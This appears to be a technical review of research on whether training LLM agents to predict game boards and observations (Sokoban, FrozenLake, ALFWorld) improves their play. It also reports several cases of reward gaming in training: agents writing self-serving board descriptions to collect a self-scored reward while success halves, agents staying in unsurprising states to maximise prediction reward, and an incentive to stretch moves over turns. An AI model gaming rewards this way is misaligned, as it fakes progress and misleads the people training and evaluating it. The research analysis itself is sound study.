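Researchers use probes to look for a board that a network may have formed on its own. They can also train an agent to write out the current board and the next one before it moves, to see whether it plays better. In *VAGEN*, Wang and colleagues reward correct descriptions and predictions while the agent learns to play. Chen and colleagues instead fine-tune their models on text that contains the true boards, then train them to play by reinforcement learning. Both methods raise success rates, but each changes several things at once, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better prediction.

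### Five forms of reasoning

The agent in *VAGEN* is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that sees each board as a picture. Every puzzle needs at least five moves, so the four-move worked board would be too easy to include.

Wang and colleagues trained five versions of this agent, each with a different required reply format. They gave the agent a small reward on every turn for following its format. The table shows the percentage of test boards each version solved. The last row shows the result of adding the reward for correct descriptions and predictions and changing the training algorithm.

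| Form of reasoning | What the agent writes before its moves | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Free reasoning | 14 | 14 |
| No reasoning | Nothing | 57 | 9 |
| Free reasoning | Any text | 57 | 68 |
| Estimation only | Current board, plan | 56 | 68 |
| Prediction only | Plan, next board | 41 | 76 |
| Both | Current board, plan, next board | 61 | 71 |
| Both, full method | Current board, plan, next board | 79 | 74 |

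Without the extra reward, describing and predicting the board gave the best Sokoban result, but it beat free reasoning and no reasoning by only four points. On a test of 128 puzzles, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about four points, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

The version trained on prediction alone did much worse than the others on Sokoban but better than all of them, including the full method, on FrozenLake. One possible reason is that predicting a push in Sokoban requires the positions of the player, the box and the nearby walls, which this version never writes down. On FrozenLake only the player moves, so it has less to track. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model only to describe the board or only to predict it can hurt performance when the model's existing knowledge fits the task poorly.

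The order of the reply limits how the agent can use a prediction. Before it gives its moves, the agent could in principle notice that its plan leads to a dead end and choose different moves, but the format does not require it to compare several plans. On the next turn, it describes the new picture from scratch and does not have to check it against the earlier prediction.

On Sokoban, the training algorithm mattered more than the form of reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept both the description and the prediction but tried three other reinforcement learning set-ups, with which the agent solved 18%, 20% and 38% of the puzzles. One of these set-ups also trained the agent on the tokens of its observations, which the agent hadn't written.

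### The reward for a correct board

In the full method, the agent earns a reward for its reasoning on every turn:

r_reason = β_s · M(ŝₜ, sₜ) + β_w · M(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁)

Here ŝₜ is the agent's description of the current board and ŝₜ₊₁ its prediction of the next one, while sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the true boards. M is 1 if the LLM judge accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't, although the method also allows partial credit from a rule-based comparison. Both weights, β_s and β_w, are 0.5. The total reward for a turn is

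rₜ = r_reason + r_format + R(sₜ, aₜ)

where r_format is up to 0.5 for the correct form and R is the game's own reward, including 10 for a win. A turn with an accepted description and an accepted prediction therefore earns one tenth as much for its reasoning as the agent gets for winning.

Because agents receive the reasoning and format rewards each turn, an agent that could win in one turn might earn up to 3 points more by spreading the same moves over three turns, minus any small penalties for delay. Discounting later rewards would reduce this incentive. The lenient judge is a bigger problem, since it could accept a prediction because the agent had won.

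### The change to credit assignment

The full method also changes how training assigns credit to the parts of a reply. A second network, the critic, estimates V, the reward still to come, and training compares the outcome with that estimate. The ordinary version assigns the game's total reward to the agent's last token and passes it back through everything the agent wrote during the game.

The full method first calculates an advantage for each turn, which measures how much better the turn went than the critic expected:

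δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here γ is again the discount factor, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a surprise on a later turn affects the credit for earlier turns. The method then adds Aₜ at the last token of turn t and spreads it back over only that turn's tokens.

Suppose an agent plays Down, Left, Down on the worked board in its first turn and Right in its second. If it predicts the first result wrongly and the second correctly, the first turn earns a lower reward. Training can then discourage the wrong prediction even though the agent wins. A single reward at the end would credit both turns for the win.

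The full method's 18-point gain on Sokoban could come from the reward, the credit assignment or both. Wang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the changes. In the training curves, the reward alone consistently improved on the basic version, while the new credit assignment alone gave large but uneven gains and could make training unstable. This is reasonable evidence that the reward helped, but it doesn't show how many of the 18 points came from the reward.

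A separate experiment tested free reasoning with and without the new credit assignment. Success on Sokoban was 43% in both cases, but the main comparison gives 57% for free reasoning. Unless the two experiments used different settings, the same training method can produce results 14 points apart, a gap almost as large as the gain from the full method.

The gain also depended on the model. On Sokoban, the full method raised success from 63% to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 36% to 39% for InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family.

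### When other groups used the method

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores for the same 3-billion-parameter model. The agent that described and predicted the board solved 41% of Sokoban puzzles and 43% of FrozenLake maps, and the full method raised these to 52% and 54%. The researchers allowed four turns instead of three, which should have helped, but they also sampled the agent's replies with more randomness.

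The methods ranked in the same order in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Free reasoning scored 27% and 30%, well below the version with both description and prediction. These results therefore support the value of describing and predicting the board more strongly than the original results do, but they make it less certain how high the scores should be.

*What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists 79% and 72% for the full method, close to the original 79% and 74%. At least some of its figures may be copied from the original rather than independently replicated, since those for the version without the extra reward match the original to two decimal places on all five tasks.

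Liu and colleagues also measured the share of the agent's moves that changed the board in a useful way. On Sokoban, this share peaked at about 80% for agents trained with the method from *VAGEN*. These agents often pushed against walls, which they would have little reason to do if they predicted blocked moves correctly and acted on those predictions.

### Rewards for explaining a move and for being surprised

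To reduce such moves, Liu and colleagues train the agent to reason backwards as well. It looks at its descriptions of the board before and after a turn, and scores each possible action from −5 to 5 by how well the action explains the change. Writing v(a) for the score of the action it really took, the extra reward is

r = (v(a) − max v(a′)) / 10

where the maximum is over all the other actions. After the first push on the worked board, the player is at (3,2), and walls block both Down and Right. Either action would leave the board as it is, so an accurate scorer would rate them equally and the reward would be zero. Left changes the board in a way that no other action can, so it earns a positive reward.

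Without a judge, this method raised success from 41% to 58% on Sokoban and from 43% to 75% on FrozenLake, and the share of the agent's Sokoban moves that were effective rose above 95%. It may have worked mainly by discouraging useless moves. An agent can learn not to walk into walls without getting better at predicting where a pushed box will go.

The reward also depends on the agent's own descriptions, so the game doesn't have to supply the true board. But the agent can earn the reward by writing descriptions that make its action easy to guess. When Liu and colleagues gave the reward too much weight, the agent soon earned nearly the maximum, while its success rate on Sokoban halved to 29%. The method also stopped helping when the model could see its earlier actions while scoring them, because it could read the answer directly.

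Li, Hou and colleagues do almost the opposite, rewarding the agent when its prediction does not match the next picture so that it explores situations it doesn't yet understand. In their table, this reward raises Sokoban success from 61% to 74% without a judge, and FrozenLake from 71% to 73%. They also use this mismatch to train the part of the model that processes images, so the agent may be winning more because it sees the board better.

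Agents therefore improved when they were rewarded for correct predictions, for actions that explain a change, and even for failed predictions. Higher success after any of this training is weak evidence that the agent has learned to predict the board more accurately.

### Fine-tuning on the true boards

Chen and colleagues call their method SPA, short for Self-Experience Agent. It uses printed boards with the added coordinates and has four steps:

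1. The untrained model plays the game. In each reply it writes the current board, a plan, the next board and its moves.
2. The game program replaces both boards in the reply with the true ones, but leaves the plan and the moves alone.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the corrected replies. Chen and colleagues use 1,280 samples and go through them five times.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to win, without an extra reward for correct predictions.

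The sample reply in their Sokoban prompt gives the moves Down, Left, Down for the worked board and predicts that the player will end at (4,1) and the box at (4,2). If a model made the same moves but predicted that the box would still be at (3,2), the second step would correct the box's position. If the moves were bad, the third step would train the model to repeat them.

The FrozenLake prompt includes a warning about slippery ice, and the corrected board is the one that actually came next. A single example therefore doesn't show the other places where the player could have landed, but the model could learn from many examples how often each outcome occurs.

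Fine-tuning initially makes the models play worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's success rate fell from 15.7% to 8.3% on Sokoban and from 18.6% to 9.8% on FrozenLake before reinforcement learning began. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the same model reached 59.8% on Sokoban and 70.9% on FrozenLake. Reinforcement learning without coordinates or fine-tuning reached only 25.6% and 22.1%.

### How much of the gain comes from fine-tuning

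Much of the Sokoban gain comes from the coordinates in the prompt, which alone raise success to 52.7%. The next table separates the two effects for all four models. "Prediction reward" is Chen and colleagues' adaptation of the *VAGEN* method to printed boards with coordinates. All figures are Pass@1 in per cent after reinforcement learning.

| Game and model | Ordinary training | With coordinates | Coordinates and prediction reward | SPA |
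|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 16.9 | 20.4 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 25.6 | 52.7 | 44.5 | 59.8 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 26.2 | 31.9 | 49.7 |
| Sokoban, LLaMA3.2-1B-Instruct | 21.2 | 31.6 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 22.8 | 24.2 | 25.8 | 46.9 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22.1 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 70.9 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.6 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
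| FrozenLake, LLaMA3.2-1B-Instruct | 10.8 | 19.3 | 24.5 | 64.8 |

The fine-tuning stage adds about 7 points on Sokoban and 43 on FrozenLake for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the paper's main example. Its Sokoban gain is the smallest of the four models, as the other three gain between 16 and 24 points. These are again single training runs, but SPA scored highest in all eight rows, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

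With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, fine-tuning again raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's success rate only slightly on Sokoban, from 40.5% to 42.2%, but much more on FrozenLake, from 31.3% to 74.1%.

SPA also improves the success rate over several attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's Sokoban Pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its Pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. Chen and colleagues call this "exploration collapse", in which the model gets better at one way of playing and stops trying others that would have solved different boards. With SPA, Pass@8 instead rose to 69.5%.

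They also counted the distinct positions that the models visited. On Sokoban, 12.5% of these positions lay on at least one winning path with ordinary training, and 48.0% did with SPA. This comparison is of limited use because a model that wins more often, for whatever reason, will usually have a larger share of its positions on winning paths.

### The comparison with a prediction reward

Chen and colleagues conclude that their version of the method from *VAGEN* brings little improvement. In their results for the two grid games, however, the prediction reward raised success over coordinates alone in seven of the eight rows of the table. It lowered success by eight points in the other row, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Sokoban. The method failed almost completely on Sudoku.

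SPA still did better in every row. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra reward during reinforcement learning interferes with learning to win, but a separate fine-tuning stage does not. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The comparison also provides little evidence about agents that see pictures. When the prompt already contains the coordinates, a model can describe the current board by copying them, so it has little to learn from a reward for accurate descriptions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their version may not show the method at its best.

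### What part of the training text matters

Chen and colleagues varied the fine-tuning text to find out what the model learns from it. The table shows results, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Sokoban after reinforcement learning.

| Training | Coordinates in the prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| True boards, five passes | Yes | 59.8 | 69.5 |
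| True boards, one pass | Yes | 29.2 | 52.7 |
| The model's own stated boards | Yes | 39.2 | 44.2 |
| True boards after random moves, five passes | Yes | 20.2 | 50.0 |
| True boards after random moves, one pass | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No fine-tuning, plan only | No | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| True boards, prediction without plan | No | 28.9 | 37.3 |
| True boards, prediction and plan | No | 36.3 | 40.6 |

In a further test, the current and next boards in the fine-tuning text were hidden and the model was trained only on the rest. Fine-tuning then brought no improvement, so the earlier gains didn't come merely from practising the reply format or from extra training on the model's own moves. But because both boards were hidden together, the test can't show whether the gains came from describing the current board or predicting the next one.

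The boards also have to be correct. When the model trained on its own stated boards, its success rate fell to 39.2%, below the 52.7% it reached without fine-tuning. The prompt already gave the current coordinates, so many of the mistakes in these boards were probably in the predictions. If so, this result is the paper's best evidence that prediction accuracy matters during training.

The random-move test has a serious flaw, although it seems to show that a model needs examples from its own play. Random moves should be good examples for learning the rules, as random sequences were in the street-map and Othello experiments, and they include many collisions that a sensible player avoids.

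Here, however, the training text also included the random moves, each after the fixed sentence "I will push the box to the target." The model therefore learned to state a sensible plan and then move at random. This may explain its poor results, even if it learned more about the rules. Computing the loss only on the boards would test this.

The comparison of plans and predictions has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues argue that adding prediction to planning helps, because success rose from 25.6% with a plan alone to 36.3% with both. But the plan-only model is the ordinary one, which had no fine-tuning stage, so the 10.7-point difference includes any other benefit of fine-tuning, such as practice in describing the current board.

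The two fine-tuned versions without coordinates allow a fairer comparison. Adding a plan to the prediction raised success from 28.9% to 36.3%, so predictions seem to help more when the model also writes a plan. Measuring the value of prediction itself would require a third fine-tuned version with the true current board and the plan but no next board.

SPA improved considerably with longer fine-tuning. After one pass through the examples, it did much worse than training with coordinates alone, and it needed five passes to reach 59.8%. Between one and five passes, the average number of moves per game fell from 8.5 to 6.4. A model may need many repetitions to learn the boards well enough to benefit from them, but the improvement could also come from better practice with the reply format, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

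### How accurately the trained model predicts

Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that fine-tuning only partly teaches the model the rules, although they write on their project page that it "teaches the rules". Right after fine-tuning on Sokoban, the model predicted the next board correctly 31.9% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 44.4% after 100 steps of reinforcement learning and averaged 46.6% between steps 301 and 500.

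One reply can contain several moves, so these figures understate how accurately the model predicts a single move. If every prediction covered three moves and errors were independent, 31.9% would correspond to about 68% per move, and 46.6% to about 78%. Even at the higher accuracy, the model's predictions would be unreliable for planning a six-move solution, because it would get both three-move replies right only about 22% of the time.

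The rise may also overstate what the model learned during reinforcement learning, because the model chooses the moves whose results it predicts. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* instead tests predictions on 512 unseen samples per benchmark before and after training. Testing on a fixed set of Sokoban moves, including blocked pushes, would similarly distinguish better prediction from a change in which moves the model chooses.

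The project page's example reply contains a mistake. The player is directly below a box and moves Up, which should push the box up if the way is free. The predicted board instead shows the box in the cell where the player was standing and the player to its right. A reply can therefore have the right form and still break the rules, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

Chen and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as a starting point for reinforcement learning, not as a simulator that can predict the result of any action. Prediction accuracy largely levelled off while success kept rising, so most of the later improvement in play must have come from something other than better prediction.

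### Larger boards and a different game

A model that has learned how pushing works should also be able to push boxes on a larger board. Chen and colleagues trained a model with SPA on 6 by 6 Sokoban boards with one box and tested it on 10 by 10 boards with two. It solved 0.9% of the larger boards, compared with 0.1% for a baseline trained directly on them. Over several attempts, the scores were 3.1% and 0.8%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the skill carries over, but the scores are so close to zero that a few boards could account for the difference.

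On FrozenLake, the Sokoban-trained model scored 15.9%, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model. Pass@8 was 49.2% for both. The two games share four directions and the rule that a move normally covers one cell, but whatever the model learned about these on Sokoban did not help it on FrozenLake.

Transfer within FrozenLake worked better. A model fine-tuned on 4 by 4 maps and then trained by reinforcement learning on 6 by 6 maps learned faster and played better than models without this fine-tuning. However, it had extra training data, and it still did worse than a model fine-tuned on 6 by 6 maps from the start.

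These tests measure how well the model plays, so we can't tell from them whether its predictions also failed on larger Sokoban boards. Testing the same model's one-move predictions on the 10 by 10 boards would show whether it had learned the rule for a push or only what pushes look like in a 6 by 6 room.

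## Whether better prediction leads to better play

Agents that learn to predict the next board often win more games afterwards, but better prediction may not be the cause. The same training also gives the model hundreds of updates and practice in the required format, and it may change how long the model reasons and how often it repeats itself. Any of these could improve its play.

To find out whether better prediction causes better play, researchers have to change what the model learns about the environment while keeping the rest of the training the same, or compare agents that differ in only one respect.

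| Possible cause of better play | Control |
|---|---|
| More training of any kind | Reward answers at random for the same number of updates |
| Better formatting | Reward every well-formed answer, whatever it predicts |
| Practice in writing about the environment | Score each prediction against a real observation from a different situation |
| Longer reasoning | Compare agents that reason at equal length |
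| Less looping | Compare agents that repeat themselves equally often |

On the worked board, training with a mismatched target could reward the model for predicting that the opening move, Down, leads to the board that actually follows Left. The model would still be trained to write Sokoban boards, but it would learn the wrong result for Down.

### True, mismatched and random targets

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, used both mismatched targets and random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two text environments, the household tasks of ALFWorld and the simulated science experiments of ScienceWorld. The model reads a history and an action, then writes eight predictions of the next observation. An embedding model compares each prediction with a target, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the cosine similarity is above 0.8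 and 0 otherwise. Training makes prediction i more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Che and colleagues trained one version of the model on the true next observations, another on real observations from other examples, and a third with rewards decided by coin flips. None was rewarded for completing a task. After about 620 updates, each version attempted every test task 64 times. All figures in the table are percentages. A failed action is a step on which the environment carried out no action, for example because the command was invalid.

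| Environment and training | Correct predictions | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Failed actions | Steps spent looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, possible actions listed: untrained | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 24.7 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.3 | 2.1 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 19.5 | 1.9 |
| ALFWorld, no list: untrained | 45.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 | 66.3 |
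| True targets | 57.0 | 9.0 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 14.5 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 6.1 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 14.3 | 74.1 | 55.7 | 4.7 |
| ScienceWorld, no list: untrained | 36.7 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 85.6 | 48.2 |
| True targets | 71.7 | 1.7 | 11.5 | 75.9 | 38.9 |
| Mismatched targets | 10.1 | 1.1 | 14.5 | 71.2 | 45.4 |
| Coin flips | 33.9 | 1.3 | 16.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |

Training on mismatched targets made the model predict much worse than before, yet it tripled Pass@1 on ALFWorld with listed actions. Pass@1 rose by 26 points with true targets, 23 with mismatched targets and 19 with coin flips, so most of the gain didn't require better predictions. Coin flips are a slightly less clean control on ALFWorld because they also raised prediction accuracy by seven points.

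The drop in failed actions is a more likely explanation. With listed actions, the untrained model took about 29 steps per game but carried out only about 11 actions. The trained versions carried out 19 to 21, so they had more chances to find and move things.

Longer reasoning explains the results less well. The average output per step grew from 113 tokens to 122 with true targets, 132 with mismatched targets and 150 with coin flips, but Pass@1 was highest with true targets and lowest with coin flips. The trained versions also switched from one proposed action to another more often, on 11.7% of steps with either true targets or coin flips, compared with 6.0% before training. However, a language model labelled these switches, and a later review confirmed only 40 of 60.

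Looping almost disappeared on ALFWorld under all three kinds of training, so reducing it doesn't require correct targets either. But less looping may be a result of better play as well as a cause, since an agent whose commands work has less need to repeat them.

Che and colleagues found a similar pattern with a training method that uses no reward. The model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the next observation. Showing the copy a mismatched observation lowered Pass@1 only from 29.3% to 26.7%.

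### What correct targets still add

When the actions were listed, models trained on true targets scored 2.8 points higher on ALFWorld Pass@1 than models trained on mismatched targets, and 6.9 points higher than models trained on coin flips. Che and colleagues appear to have trained one model per condition, so the 2.8-point gap could easily be due to chance. That gap also disappeared when each model had eight attempts at a task. When the actions were not listed, true targets gave the worst results of the three.

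Che and colleagues got a larger estimate from another control, in which they scored the eight predictions against the true observation and then shuffled the scores among them. Pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 28.4%, so about 9 of the 26 points depended on rewarding the right predictions. When the predictions were scored against mismatched targets, shuffling the scores lowered Pass@1 by 2.8 points. Rewarding resemblance to any real observation may therefore help a little, perhaps because the model learns how the environment's observations are worded.

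The result for shuffled scores also casts doubt on the high Pass@64 of the coin-flip version. Neither reward contains information about which of the eight predictions is best, yet the version trained on shuffled true scores reached only 71.5%, compared with 87.2% for coin flips. When two uninformative rewards give results this far apart, it is hard to conclude much from the three-point lead of coin flips over true targets.

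The accuracy figures come from an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is instructed not to penalize errors in details that the model could not have known. If the agent walks to a countertop, the prediction needn't name the right objects on it. This is fair as a test of what an action does, but ALFWorld is largely a game of finding things, so the judge could miss the kind of prediction that helps most. For example, a model that learns to expect knives on countertops may search better without scoring higher.

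The model did learn something from the true targets. Without using a judge, Che and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the probability that each version assigned to the true next observation with the probability it assigned to a mismatched one. The version trained on true targets favoured the true observation more strongly than the version trained on mismatched targets, by a factor of about 10,000 on average. After reasoning, the two versions still chose similar actions.

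These tests all use the prompt that asks for a prediction. The model may have learned to answer that prompt wrongly while keeping its knowledge of what actions do, which it could use when a different prompt asks it to act. The experiment rules out more accurate written predictions as the main cause of the gain, but it doesn't show that the agent acts without any internal model of the consequences.

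### The format-only control

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* attributes the gain to prediction. Che and colleagues examined the same method, with the same base model on ALFWorld and the same similarity threshold. The untrained model plays 2,048 training tasks three times each, and a program turns the games into examples that each contain a history, an action and the next observation. A second model, fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, identifies the examples that are easy to predict, and training keeps only a tenth of these easy examples.

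The method gained about 20 points on ALFWorld and also improved the model's predictions. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, accepted 11% of predictions before training and 67% afterwards. They accepted a prediction only if everything critical to the task was right, a stricter standard than that of Che and colleagues' judge.

The format-only version used the same data and training budget, but its success rate barely rose. The researchers concluded that neither formatting nor exposure to the environment could explain the rest of the gain.

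This conflicts with the coin-flip result. The format reward added 2 points and the coin flip added 19, although neither contains any information about the next observation.

This may be because every advantage is zero when all eight answers earn the same reward, so the reward has no effect on the model. A model that formats 99% of its answers correctly gets eight equal rewards 92% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model that formats half of them correctly. The format-only model may therefore have learned almost nothing from the same number of training steps, in which case the control doesn't rule out the effects of further training.

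It is less clear why coin flips help at all, since every answer is equally likely to gain or lose. One possible cause is a small bonus for varied output, which Che and colleagues included in all their reinforcement learning runs. A run without the bonus would test this.

The effect also depends on the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports different outcomes for two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, after training on the same answers with the same random rewards. Che and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models, so random rewards might help other models much less.

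The two studies also used different data. Che and colleagues trained for one pass on examples from a stronger model's play, while the other study trained for two passes on the model's own filtered games. Running the coin-flip control on the second dataset would show whether this matters. Until then, the mismatched targets are better evidence, because the model still learns from its rewards and only its prediction targets change.

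Che and colleagues didn't test training to predict followed by training to win. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, agents trained in that order solved 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 81.0% for agents trained only to win. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found in *From Word to World* that agents did better on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld if they learned to predict before reinforcement learning. Neither comparison included mismatched targets, so these gains may have the same ambiguity.

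### When accurate prediction makes play worse

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents to predict and to win at the same time. In one set of ALFWorld runs, the model benefited from learning to reproduce the next observation as an extra task, but not because of the observations' content. It solved 68.6% of ALFWorld tasks in one comparison and 57.9% in another when trained with true observations, and 78.8% and 67.9% when trained with shuffled or random text instead.

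When Wang instead rewarded accurate predictions during play, agents on ALFWorld ended up predicting almost perfectly and solving almost nothing. The cause is again the division by the standard deviation. Suppose that every attempt in a group fails, and attempt i has the total reward C + λsᵢ, where C is the same for all of them, sᵢ measures its predictions and λ is a small weight. Its advantage is

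Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσₛ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

The weight cancels, so a reward meant to be minor has as much influence as winning would. The agent can then score well by staying where nothing surprising happens, such as by walking into the same wall on every turn in Sokoban. *VAGEN* uses a critic instead of comparing attempts within a group, so its agents don't face this exact problem.

Evidence from another puzzle, the Rubik's Cube, supports training on prediction. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to solve the cube. Some networks first learned to predict the cube's colours after random moves. Linear probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from these networks than from the others, and editing the represented state more often changed the next move to one that suited the edited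 state.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the amount of prediction training across 41 networks. Networks with higher probe accuracy gained more from later reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.80 on the 2 × 2 × 2 cube and 0.35 on the 3 × 3 × 3. But the networks with the best representations had usually also trained the longest, and none was trained on the wrong cubes as a control, so some or all of the larger gains may have come from the extra training rather than from knowledge of the cube. The edits are still good evidence that the networks used the state.

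### Agents with a perfect simulator

Another way to test the link is to give an agent correct predictions and see whether it wins more. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models that accept images and tasks that included FrozenLake and Sokoban. On each turn, the agent could act in the real game or try an action in an exact copy of it. The table shows the percentage of boards each agent solved without and with access to the copy, and the percentage on which it used the copy at least once.

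| Model | FrozenLake, without | FrozenLake, with | Used | Sokoban, without | Sokoban, with | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 39 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 58 | 45 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86 | 89 | 72 | 3 | 0 | 88 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 89 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70 | 66 | 98 | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 59 | 55 | 81 | 2 | 3 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36 | 45 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
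| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59 | 58 | 69 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61 | 45 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On FrozenLake, average success was 60% with or without the simulator. On Sokoban, it rose from about 2% to 3% with the simulator. The percentages imply 64 boards per game, so GPT-5 improved from four solved Sokoban boards to nine. Some of the changes must be noise, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B never used the simulator on Sokoban and still solved one fewer board.

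How often a model used the simulator had little to do with how much it benefited. Llama-4-Maverick consulted the simulator on nearly every board and did slightly worse on FrozenLake, while GPT-5 consulted it on a fifth of the boards and had the largest gain. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task.

Agents with access to the simulator often planned the same step repeatedly, misread the simulated result or lost track of the goal. They also tended to check one idea instead of comparing several. GPT-4o classified the causes of success and failure, so the exact share of each cause is uncertain. Agents that made more simulator calls won less often, but this may be partly because they made more calls on harder boards.

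The procedure may have discouraged simulation. According to Qian and colleagues, simulated and real steps count towards the same limit, so each simulation leaves the agent fewer real steps.

A simulator also predicts only the results of the moves that the agent tries. On the worked board, it would show that pushing the box up twice puts it at (1,2), but not that the box can never leave. To find a solution by simulation alone, the agent would have to search through sequences of moves, and there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. These results show that correct predictions aren't enough for good play, at least for models of 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, among the newest of the nine models, gained the most on both board games, so current models may use a simulator better.

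### Choosing between predicted outcomes

Predictions help more when a program controls their use. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a trained ALFWorld agent propose four actions at every step. A second model predicted the result of each action, and a critic estimated the chance of winning from there. The agent then took the action with the highest estimate.

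| How the agent chose among four proposed actions | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Most frequent proposal | 56.9 |
| Results predicted by an untrained model | 61.7 |
| Results predicted by a trained model | 66.4 |
| True results | 70.4 |

Every row used the same agent and critic, so the steady rise across the last three rows is strong evidence that better prediction can cause better play. Better prediction helps here because the critic turns each prediction into an estimate of success, whereas the agents with a simulator had to work out that estimate themselves.

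Gao and colleagues also used these comparisons to train the agent, which then played without the predictor. One version of this method solved 88.4% of ALFWorld tasks when the predictor kept learning from new games, and 76.3% when it stayed fixed. The 76.3% figure comes from a single run, but a similar gap appeared on ScienceWorld.

Predictions can also prevent an irreversible mistake. In WebShop, an attempt ends when the agent buys something. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the predicted outcome was a success. With up to four checks, the success rate rose for all seven agents, by 1.6 to 9.3 points.

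### From household games to Sokoban and FrozenLake

No one appears to have trained agents on Sokoban or FrozenLake with Che and colleagues' controls, and there are reasons to expect different results from those on ALFWorld. Much of the gain on ALFWorld came with a sharp fall in failed actions. Sokoban has only four moves, so an agent has fewer ways to give an invalid command, though it can still waste moves walking into walls. Persistence also helps less in Sokoban, because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas an ALFWorld agent can usually put a mug down and try another cupboard.

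The predictions that help play also differ between the two kinds of game. Gao and colleagues found that their predictor was exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. The new objects mattered most for play. When the researchers removed them from the true results, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%, barely above the score for choosing the most frequent proposal.

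An overhead view of a Sokoban board shows everything on it, so prediction can't help the agent search for objects. It can only help the agent work out where a series of pushes will lead, and small errors matter more in this planning than in household tasks. A Sokoban agent that misplaces a box by one cell may plan every later push from the wrong side, whereas a household agent that expects the wrong fork on a countertop can carry on.

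Correct targets may therefore matter more in Sokoban. The fine-tuning experiments with true boards also suggest this, since a model trained on its own boards, which were often wrong, did worse than one without fine-tuning. However, that training made the model copy whole replies, so it isn't directly comparable to a reward for mismatched predictions.

FrozenLake without slipping is closer to the household games in one respect, because an agent that wanders but avoids the holes can still reach the goal. General improvements such as fewer wasted moves could therefore account for more of the gain there. On slippery ice, moves are partly random, so a reward for predicting the next position correctly would sometimes penalize an agent that understands the rules.

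A direct test on Sokoban would train three agents, one on true next boards, one on boards that follow a different move from the same position, and one on coin flips. A program could grade all three on the same fixed set of moves. If the agent trained on true boards predicted pushes better than the other two but won no more often, better prediction would not explain any improvement in its play.
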